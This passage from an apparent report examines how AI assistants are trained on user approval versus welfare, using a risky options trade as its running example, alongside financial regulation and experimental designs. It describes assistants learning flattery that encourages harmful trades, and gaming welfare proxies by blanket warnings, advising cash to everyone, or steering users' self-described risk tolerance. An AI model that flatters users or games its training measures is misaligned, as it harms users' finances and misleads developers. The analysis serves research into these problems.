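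The UK's Consumer Duty, which began to apply in July 2023, is broader. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that the Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must communicate so that people can make properly informed decisions and take responsibility for them.

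| | Regulation Best Interest | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Brokers and their staff | Regulated firms serving retail customers |
| What it covers | Recommendations | Design, price, communication and support |
| Main test | Was this in the customer's interest when the broker recommended it? | Did the firm act to deliver good outcomes? |
| After the sale | No general duty to monitor the account | Firms must monitor customers' outcomes |

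Under the American rule, regulators judge a recommendation by what the broker could reasonably have known at the time, so a recommendation can be sound even if it loses money. Grading the decision deals with outcome bias in the same way. The British rule gives firms a reason to look at results across many customers, where luck partly averages out, though it doesn't guarantee that every customer does well either.

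Regulation Best Interest also covers a series of trades that each look reasonable but together are excessive. American regulators have long treated replacing a portfolio six times a year, or costs above 20% of its value, as signs of excessive trading. The most active fifth of Barber and Odean's households replaced theirs about two and a half times a year, at a cost of about 6%. The rule wouldn't have protected these households, because they chose their own trades. But a developer that borrowed these thresholds would miss most of the harm in that study.

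Regulation Best Interest makes brokers responsible for their advice but leaves most choices to customers. It doesn't apply when someone asks a broker to place an order without having received a recommendation, so customers can usually still buy what a broker wouldn't recommend.

Evidence on what these duties achieve is limited. The best American studies are of stricter fiduciary duties, which require undivided loyalty to the client. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied variable annuities, a retirement product that often carries high fees. Sales of the most expensive annuities fell by about half after the Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary rule for retirement advice, which a court struck down in 2018. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared states with and without a fiduciary duty for brokers and found that the duty raised annuity buyers' risk-adjusted returns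 by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Duties to clients can therefore change what people buy, but neither study measures the effect of Regulation Best Interest.

The evidence from trading apps about the Consumer Duty is only descriptive. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of an FCA review of 12 trading app companies, all of them knew that they should use notifications and similar features responsibly, but some didn't adequately check whether customers understood high-risk investments. Large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on apps with many engagement features than on those with few, after adjusting for demographics. The FCA warned against reading this as cause and effect, partly because only the apps with many engagement features offered cryptocurrency and contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on prices. The comparison also doesn't show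 whether losses fell after the Duty began.

### Which assistants have these duties

In Britain, a company needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain activities as a business, whatever technology it uses. Regulated advice generally means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. An assistant that tells a user with $20,000 to buy particular options seems to be making such a recommendation.

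According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA nevertheless treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes this position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). Mills acknowledges that general-purpose models may give highly personal recommendations that resemble advice, while their developers have no equivalent duties.

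Many users don't know this. EconoTimes reports that in a survey of people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In another survey, only 40% recognised that someone who got investment advice from a general-purpose tool would have no formal recourse.

The FCA has asked developers for clear disclaimers but has no plans for extra AI regulations. A senior official told Professional Adviser in October 2026 that the FCA would not advocate a change in the law. The regulatory boundary could still move. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Mills Review recommended examining the effects of general-purpose models within three to six months. Under a UK plan for adopting AI in finance, the FCA's conclusions would inform the Treasury's work on the boundary, according to Retail Banker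 International.

The rules are stricter for assistants that take actions. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for companies whose AI products carry out financial tasks. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they change. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a developer can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

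American law is also unclear. Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers, and most AI developers aren't brokers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people paid to advise others about securities, with an exception for publishers of impersonal advice. It is debatable whether an assistant that tailors an answer to one person's savings fits that exception. According to Law360, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman in June 2026 how the agency views brokerage and advice provided through AI agents. Advisory firms that use AI still have their usual duties to clients, as Misra (2026) points out in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*.

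The question is pressing because people can already trade through assistants. PYMNTS describes Co-Invest, an app inside ChatGPT and Claude that gives access to more than 500 markets, including shares, currencies and cryptocurrency. Users confirm each order with a tap. Robinhood lets customers decide whether an AI agent must ask before it trades. These checks help when an agent misreads an instruction. But a tap is also in-the-moment approval, and it doesn't protect a user whom the assistant has just persuaded to buy.

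### What developers say they aim for

Because the law is unsettled, users of general-purpose assistants depend mostly on the standards that developers set for themselves. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, and it should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about them would be. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming.

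The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralizing. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. The document therefore combines all three standards but gives no formula for trading them off.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on autonomy. The 2025 versions describe the assistant as a tool for empowering people and ask it not to flatter them. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. Like Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't want engagement for its own sake.

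Under either document, a good reply to the user with $20,000 would probably explain how easily they could lose the money, then help if they still wanted to go ahead. A broker does something similar when placing an order for a trade they wouldn't recommend.

These documents state aims, and there is much less evidence about training. Both companies train toward the documents, but neither has published how much weight it gives users' long-term interests against their immediate approval. Tests of finished models provide some indirect evidence. In Powdthavee's study, Claude kept warning about frauds under pressure, and the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was roughly neutral toward replies that risked distorting users' judgement. Both results are compatible with training that gives real weight to welfare, but neither can show that the constitution was the cause.

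### Paternalism and other objections

The most obvious objection is that a developer shouldn't decide what is good for its users. People who want to spend $5,000 a year on an exciting hobby don't need a company's permission, and an assistant that kept bringing up the cost would be irritating and disrespectful.

This is a good reason to apply a welfare score to the advice and not to the user's choice. Under the illustrative scoring above, an assistant that clearly explained the risk would lose nothing if the user bought the options anyway. If the developer instead scored the assistant by the user's balance, training would reward it for talking users out of risky choices by any means that worked. Scoring only the advice is still somewhat paternalistic, because someone has to decide which facts the assistant should mention and how strongly.

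The experts who write the criteria may also favour their own idea of a good life. Financial professionals tend to focus on retirement savings, while a user may care more about supporting relatives now or starting a business with poor odds. Criteria about fees and credit-card interest mostly avoid this problem because almost nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. Criteria about risk are harder to set, because the logarithm in the earlier calculation is an assumption about how much losses matter, and a person could disagree with it without being mistaken.

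Developers' commercial interests are another reason for doubt. Mills expects subscription tiers, referral arrangements and paid placement to blur the line between regulated and unregulated services. A developer that earned a fee whenever a user traded would have much the same conflict of interest as a broker, and could choose measures of welfare that suited its own interests. For instance, it could count how many people start investing but not how often they trade.

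Reputation gives developers a limited reason to behave well. A user who loses everything may cancel a subscription, but in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users stayed until the platform had used up all the benefit they got from it. Mills recommends a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. Such a service would have different incentives, although a public body can also get things wrong.

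Even an honest developer would be training on a proxy. The covariance condition applies to a welfare score just as it does to approval, and each measure invites its own evasions:

- An assistant scored on users' losses could recommend cash to everyone. According to Mills, people in the UK hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If a better account paid two percentage points more, they would be giving up £6 billion a year without a single visible loss.
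- One scored on mentioning risks could attach the same warning to everything.
- One scored on whether advice fits the user's tolerance for risk could lead the user to describe themselves as adventurous, since the description comes from the conversation.

The last problem is especially serious because the assistant would influence both the advice and the standard for judging it. Measures such as fees are safer, since the assistant can't lower a fee by changing how someone feels about it. But scoring only what is easy to measure would neglect other things that matter to the user. For example, an index fund with very low fees is bad advice for someone who needs the money for next month's rent.

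### Opportunity instead of welfare

The economist Robert Sugden disagrees with the starting point of this approach. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden criticised economists for writing as if they were advising a benevolent planner who would arrange other people's lives. Sugden prefers to address people directly and ask what rules they could all agree to.

Sugden's answer is that people have an interest in having more opportunities, whether or not their preferences are consistent. Bernheim and Rangel's method does not determine which choice is better for the user who keeps an index fund on quiet mornings and buys options after a notification. A welfare economist would want to know which choice is the mistake, but Sugden thinks neither needs correcting. He holds the user responsible for both, and thinks the user is better served by being able to make either choice than by having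 somebody else decide which one reflects the user's real self.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argued for "nudges" in their 2008 book *Nudge*, reply that somebody has to arrange the choices. A cafeteria, for example, must put some food at the front of the counter. They argue that whoever arranges them should try to make people better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving every option open.

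Save More Tomorrow, a plan that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, is a good example. Employees agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and could leave at any time. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Most stayed in through four pay rises, which suggests that they approved of the plan, although people also stay in plans out of inertia.

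Sugden objects that people's own judgement may not give an answer, as with Joe and the cake. The same person may approve afterwards of either nudge, toward the fund or toward the options. Sunstein granted in a 2018 reply that the standard is harder to apply when the nudge itself creates the preference. He thinks the standard still works when people had a clear preference beforehand, or when they know they have a self-control problem and want help. Sugden doubts that people want such help as often as behavioural economists suppose.

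Thaler and Sunstein seem right that an AI assistant cannot be neutral. The opportunity standard also gives a developer little to train on, because the user has the same options whether the assistant praises a plan or warns against it. A developer could use the standard to train the assistant to describe more options, such as a smaller stake or paying off a debt, but not to determine how enthusiastic it should be about each.

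Sugden's argument is much stronger against hidden steering than against open advice. An assistant that ranked investments by a secret estimate of the user's welfare would be acting as the planner he objects to. An assistant that gave its opinion when asked, and explained its reasons, would be closer to an adviser that people choose for themselves.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences represent people's values poorly, because people often construct preferences on the spot and some values don't fit on a single scale. On this view, an assistant should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Users' preferences would still matter, as a client's wishes matter to a good lawyer, but the assistant's job would involve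 more than satisfying them.

Best-interest rules, such as the requirement that brokers consider a customer's debts, are an existing example. Regulators could write them without first settling whether pleasure or knowledge makes a life go well. People with very different values can accept such a requirement because any of them may one day need advice. The proposal is therefore more practical than trying to measure welfare directly, and it depends less on each user's mood than training on approval does.

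A developer would still need to turn negotiated standards into scores, and an assistant could learn to score well without serving the user. Negotiation can also favour whoever is best organised. At present, developers write most of the standards for general-purpose assistants, and users have little say beyond their ratings.

An assistant's role is also harder to identify than a broker's. In one conversation about options, an assistant might be a tutor explaining how the contracts work, a friend hearing about a bad week at work, an adviser recommending a stake and an agent placing the order. A tutor can just answer the question, but an adviser ought to ask about the user's rent, and an agent with access to the account may need to refuse an order that exceeds a limit the user set last month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the general-purpose assistant as a role of its own, but the standards for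 that role would have to define when an explanation becomes a recommendation. The FCA is now trying to make the same distinction.

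## How to test an approval signal and choose what to train on

A developer can test whether approval is a good guide without first settling what makes a life go well. It can give similar users different styles of answer, record which style they like better, and check which one serves them better on a measure chosen in advance. If users prefer the style that serves them better, approval is probably safe to train on for that kind of request. If they prefer a different one, training on approval will tend to make the assistant worse.

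### The test in order

1. Name the interest at stake. For the user with $20,000, it might be keeping enough money for rent and emergencies (a welfare standard) or making a choice they would stand by after learning the odds (reflective endorsement). Developers can easily skip this step. Han and colleagues wrote that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes".

2. Choose the outcome measure before seeing any results. A developer could define a harmful trade as one that puts more than a tenth of the user's savings into contracts expiring within a month, whether or not it makes money. Without a fixed definition, it is easy to find some measure that favours the style one already likes. If two styles are equally good and someone compares them on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a difference at the 5% significance level.

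3. Randomize between answer styles. Each user should get only one style, because someone who has read the cautious reply will read the encouraging one differently. Everything else should stay the same, even how the text appears. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that users judged answers that appeared all at once more harshly than the same answers unfolding on the screen.

4. Collect immediate and later judgments. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a chatbot whose users were much more willing to recommend it than people in a control group were to recommend theirs. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. Developers should compare the styles at each date, because ratings can drift for other reasons. In the experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent from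 session to session whether or not it personalised its replies.

5. Compare which style each measure favours, including measures of what users did. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a useful design, in which researchers randomly gave people one of two very different AI recommendations for a pension portfolio and estimated how much of the difference carried over into their final choices.

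6. Break the results down by a few user groups chosen beforehand. In the UK trading-app experiment, Gathergood and colleagues found some evidence that flashing prices and the leaderboard, which had no clear effect on average, increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among those with high literacy.

7. Repeat the test after training, with new users. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot did very well with a reward model based on user traffic, but *CharacterFlywheel* reports that a second reward model, based on internal traffic, preferred it to the previous version only 43.7% of the time. Meta now treats a large gap between the two as a warning.

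It is hard to know how long to wait before collecting the later judgments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a product change usually point in the same direction. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, for instance, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

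The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality posts for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An encouraging reply about options is more like clickbait than like a new page layout, so a good result after one week should count for little. The platforms were also trying to predict long-run business results, which is probably easier than predicting whether users benefit.

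Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check that the short-run measures work. Even a measure that passes can fail once people try to raise it. For example, activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60, but a team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without giving users a reason to stay.

### A worked example with invented numbers

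Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 people who ask an AI assistant about buying options contracts to one of two answer styles, with one conversation each. In the encouraging style, the assistant praises the plan and adds practical tips. In the questioning style, it asks about savings and debts and explains how often such contracts expire worthless. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Style | Approved of the answer | Made a harmful trade |
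|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 400 of 500 (80%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| Questioning | 300 of 500 (60%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

Both differences are 20 percentage points, with standard errors of about 3 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

A model that predicts approval would score encouragement 0.8 and the other style 0.6. If the assistant starts out using each style half the time, fully optimised training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of encouragement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The assistant then encourages 88% of users. Harmful trades rise from 35% to 43%, but a developer who tracked only approval would see it rise from 70% to 78% and consider the training a success.

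A combined rule subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = approval rate − λ × harmful-trade rate.

Here λ is the number of thumbs-up needed to make up for one harmful trade. The two styles tie when λ is 1, so questioning is the better style for anyone who thinks a harmful trade matters more than a thumbs-up. Most people would think so when the trade puts next month's rent at risk.

A very large λ causes a different problem, because it favours an assistant that won't discuss options at all. Suppose refusing gets 20% approval and leads to harmful trades in 20% of cases, since some users trade anyway. Suppose also that the developer writes a warmer version of the questioning answers.

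| Style | Approval | Harmful trades | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 80% | 45% | −0.55 |
| Questioning | 60% | 25% | −0.15 |
| Questioning, but warmer | 70% | 26% | −0.08 |
| Refusing | 20% | 20% | −0.40 |

The warmer version scores highest because approval still counts when the harm is similar. Refusing would score higher than the original questioning style only if λ were above 8. A developer who doesn't want to choose a weight for harm could set a ceiling on it, such as 30%, and choose the style users like best below that ceiling. This also selects the warmer version, though it treats 5% and 29% as equally acceptable.

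The objections to paternalism make the harm rate better suited to choosing between styles than to scoring individual answers. The developer can use it to decide what graders should look for, such as whether the assistant asks about the user's rent.

In this example, the encouraging answers caused about 100 additional harmful trades. Nobody who expects a result like that should run the experiment with people's real savings. It is safer to start with play money, as Gathergood and colleagues did, and as Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC, did when it gave 2,430 people $10,000 each to trade in a simulated market. The developer can then test on real users only the styles that experts consider acceptable, and plan an early check for harm. After 100 conversations with each style, a gap of 20 points would already be three standard errors.

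Breaking the results down by user group requires many more people. If a group makes up a tenth of users, the example includes only about 50 of its members per style. The developer could then reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more within that group, compared with about 8 points or more for the whole sample. A group as small as the 2% of manipulable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations would have about ten members per style, so a developer would have to recruit more of them specifically to study the group.

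### Why realized returns are a poor short-run measure

Counting how much money users make might seem more objective than defining harmful trades. But returns are so noisy that the test would need a lot of people and a long time. To detect a difference of δ between two groups whose returns have a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent users needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

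The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20% and one style of advice improves them by two percentage points, then σ²/δ² is 100 and n is about 1,570. That is three times as many people as in the example, and the developer would need to wait a year for the results. Options buyers have much more variable returns. With a standard deviation of 100%, the test would need about 39,000 users per group.

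Even these numbers are too low, because investors' returns move together. A market crash that hits both groups equally cancels out of the comparison. But if the encouraging answers lead more people into technology shares, a good year for technology will make those answers look like good advice. If returns within each group had a correlation of just 0.0003 that wasn't shared with the other group, the test would need about 3,000 users per group. If the correlation were above roughly 0.0006, no number of users would be enough in a single year, because adding users wouldn't average out the movements their returns share.

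Observable costs and concentration are better short-run measures, because a developer can compare them sooner and with far fewer users. If users' annual costs have a standard deviation of three percentage points, about 140 users per group are enough to detect a one-point difference. The same number is enough to detect a ten-point difference in the share held in the largest position, if that share has a standard deviation of 30 points.

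Trading costs alone don't identify all bad advice. Someone could buy a single contract for a small fee and lose everything, so the definition of a harmful trade should include the size of the stake.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran a test much like this on Twitter. They studied whether its ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted to see. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting what users would do, such as reply, retweet, or linger for two minutes, so of the three standards, it relied on revealed preference.

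The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The extension covered the page while collecting them so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Some people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of responses.

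The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expressed anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author expressed hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
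| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So the algorithm did clearly better on engagement, slightly better on users' stated preferences overall, and worse on their stated preferences about political tweets. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed the reversal for political tweets. An average could hide a similar reversal for an assistant whose users ask for many recipes and a few investment tips.

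Registering the hypotheses was worthwhile because one of them was wrong. Milli and colleagues had predicted that a feed built to bring people back would make them happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Instead, people felt more of all four emotions. The study tested 26 outcomes, so one or two could have appeared significant by chance, but every significant result remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

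The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People may sincerely endorse such a feed, so switching from engagement to stated preference reduces anger and partisanship but still leaves a problem for anyone who thinks people should hear from their opponents.

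The audit didn't collect later judgments, so we can't tell from it whether people would still want the same tweets after a month. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with weekly surveys that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, which is encouraging for anyone looking for an equivalent of the warmer questioning style.

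### Who answers, and what they agree to share

Milli and colleagues paid people to rate every tweet they were shown, but ratings from ordinary use are voluntary and rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of an assistant for software developers rated about 200 of 36,000 replies, or 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues had far more ratings of Claude, and 75.7% of those from October 2024 were positive. Because rating is voluntary, that doesn't mean three quarters of users were happy.

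Differences in who responds can change the result a lot. If 60% of users like an answer, and they are three times as likely to rate it as those who don't, 82% of its ratings will be positive. If that ratio differs between two styles of answer, the less popular style could get a higher share of positive ratings. A developer can avoid this by inviting a random sample of users to rate an answer and making it easy to respond.

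Another option is to infer people's reactions from their next message. In the software study, this was possible for about 67% of conversations, while only 2% had a rating. Inferred reactions give a fuller picture of approval, but they don't measure anything beyond it.

Later judgments also miss the people who don't respond to follow-up surveys. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 37% of the 1,182 surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, answered again about a year later. By contrast, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, reached about 95% of their 2,302 British participants after two to three weeks.

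The simplest way to see how much the missing responses matter is to assume the worst about everyone who didn't respond, and then the best. Suppose that among those who respond later, 50% still approve of the encouraging answers and 65% of the questioning ones.

| Share who answer | Encouraging, possible range | Questioning, possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48–53% | 62–67% |
| 60% | 30–70% | 39–79% |

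If 95% of users answer, questioning wins whatever the rest think, but if only 60% answer, the missing users could reverse the result. Statistical corrections can narrow the range of possible results, but only with assumptions about why people left. The reasons matter here because people who lost all their money may be the least willing to discuss it.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried a more targeted way to ask for later judgments. Their browser extension asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant, then asks for a second rating when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 of their 182 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 of those 71 conversations, and fell in 32. The group was tiny and most of the conversations were about homework,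 so this is weak evidence about users in general, but the method can clearly detect changes of mind.

This method would need a change for financial advice. When an assistant talks someone out of a bad trade, there is no confirmation email to prompt a second rating, so the developer should also follow up on a fixed date. Rating answers can also change how users see the assistant. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with them. To measure this effect, the developer could skip the first rating for a random half of users.

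The same extension is a good model for privacy. It stores browsing history on the user's own computer, and at each follow-up it asks whether the user will share history from the relevant part of the period between the conversation and the email. A trading study could go further and ask only whether a trade exceeded a tenth of the user's savings. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the assistant's style may vary and that their behavior will be studied. They can explain the details afterwards, because someone who knows that a study is about flattery will look for it.

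Asking for consent can also bias the sample, because people who refuse to share financial data may differ from those who agree. In the Twitter audit, about 18% of those who agreed to take part never completed the data collection, either because they decided against the extension or it failed. Developers should report how many people refused and from which groups.

### Choosing a standard for each kind of request

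The best standard for a request depends mostly on what the user could lose, whether they could undo it, how soon they will see the result, and how much they know.

| | Writing style | Product advice | Risky trade | Personal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low | Low to moderate | High | Often high |
| Reversibility | Immediate | Often, by returning it | None once the money is gone | Varies |
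| Delay | None | Days to months | Days to decades | Months to years |
| User's expertise | High | Mixed | Usually low | High about their own life |
| Revealed preference | Reliable | Reliable for taste | Unreliable | Unreliable at the time |
| Reflective endorsement | Adds little | Useful after use | Useful if the user knows the odds | The best guide |
| Welfare | Adds little | Useful for overpaying | The best guide | Useful for clear dangers |
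| Train mainly on | Approval | Later ratings and price checks | Graded advice, checked against costs and concentration | Later ratings and standards for good advice |

Revealed preference works best for writing style, which usually meets all four conditions on the earlier checklist. Someone who rejects three stiff drafts of a wedding speech and keeps the fourth has seen everything they need to judge the style. Revealed preference works less well for a cover letter, because the employer's opinion of the letter matters more than the applicant's.

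The case for reflective endorsement is strongest for personal decisions, such as whether to move abroad for a partner, because no outsider can say what the right answer is and people need time to find out what they think. Immediate approval and following the advice are both poor substitutes. Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75.6% of them later reported following its advice. But two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to a chatbot about their hobbies. This is partly a test of the welfare standard, and it suggests that even advice people follow may do little for them. But such a short follow-up could miss the benefits of something like a career change.

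For risky trades, welfare is the best standard because the most important harms are measurable and nearly everyone agrees that they are harms. A user can't easily undo a loss, may wait years for a clear result, and probably knows less about options than the people selling them. Reflective endorsement still helps decide how much risk is too much, since two well-informed people with the same savings can reasonably disagree. Hindsight simulation might also help if the simulator has accurate odds.

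Product advice requires a mixture of signals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience, but no more confident that the book suited them.

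Asking people to reconsider revealed little of this influence. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and 30% to 39% kept it, depending on the version. After Salvi and colleagues told them which books had been sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points among those a chatbot had tried to persuade. Many may have been happy with their book, since the sponsored ones were no worse on average. But a shop could use the same methods to sell people whatever earns it most. Comparing the groups revealed the influence immediately. For products, a developer can also check whether something cheaper would have met the user's needs.

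A developer could sort requests automatically. Luettgau and colleagues used language models to grade how consequential each piece of advice was, how easily the user could reverse it, and how long it would take to carry out, then combined the grades into one measure of stakes. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, so sorting would matter in practice. The grades don't cover the user's expertise, but the assistant can ask about it. When a request is hard to classify, the more demanding standard makes sense, because treating a wedding speech like a risky trade would only irritate the user with a question or two.

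### Following an instruction and learning from approval

Suppose the user with $20,000 has heard the odds, has said how they will pay the rent, and tells an assistant connected to their brokerage account to buy the options anyway. The assistant places the order and the user presses thumbs-up. Whether the assistant should have placed the order is a separate question from whether developers should use the thumbs-up to train it to encourage such instructions.

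These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one because respecting the user's choice seems to require a yes to both. Placing the order affects a user who has heard the facts and made up their mind. Training affects everyone who asks later, and the first user's consent doesn't extend to them. Some of them will still be undecided and will have come to the assistant for help deciding.

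There is a good case for answering yes to the first question and no to the second. The money belongs to the user, the trade is legal, and the user may have reasons they haven't mentioned. An assistant might still refuse if the order broke a limit the user had set earlier, or if the user plainly didn't understand the contract. The reasons for placing the order don't justify telling the next person that the plan is bold and well thought out.

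The reverse combination is also possible, and worse. An assistant could refuse to place risky orders but learn from user approval to praise them, so that users would leave the conversation enthusiastic and place the orders elsewhere.

A developer can keep the questions apart in training by scoring different parts of the conversation differently. Graders can judge the advice on what it told the user before the decision, without knowing whether the user bought the options. An automatic check can confirm that the assistant placed the right order for the right amount. The user's approval can count toward what they can judge well, such as whether the explanation was clear and whether the assistant stopped warning them once they had understood. The developer needs a separate rating for each of these, because a single thumbs-up at the end could refer to any part of the conversation.

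The separation is never complete, because an assistant that learns to place orders quickly and pleasantly makes trading easier, and the trading-app experiments suggest that small design choices can lead people to trade more. The assistant could also learn to treat a user as informed after one rushed sentence about risk. The developer can test for this before orders go through by asking a random sample of users when the contract expires and how much they could lose. If many of them don't know, the assistant has been carrying out uninformed instructions.
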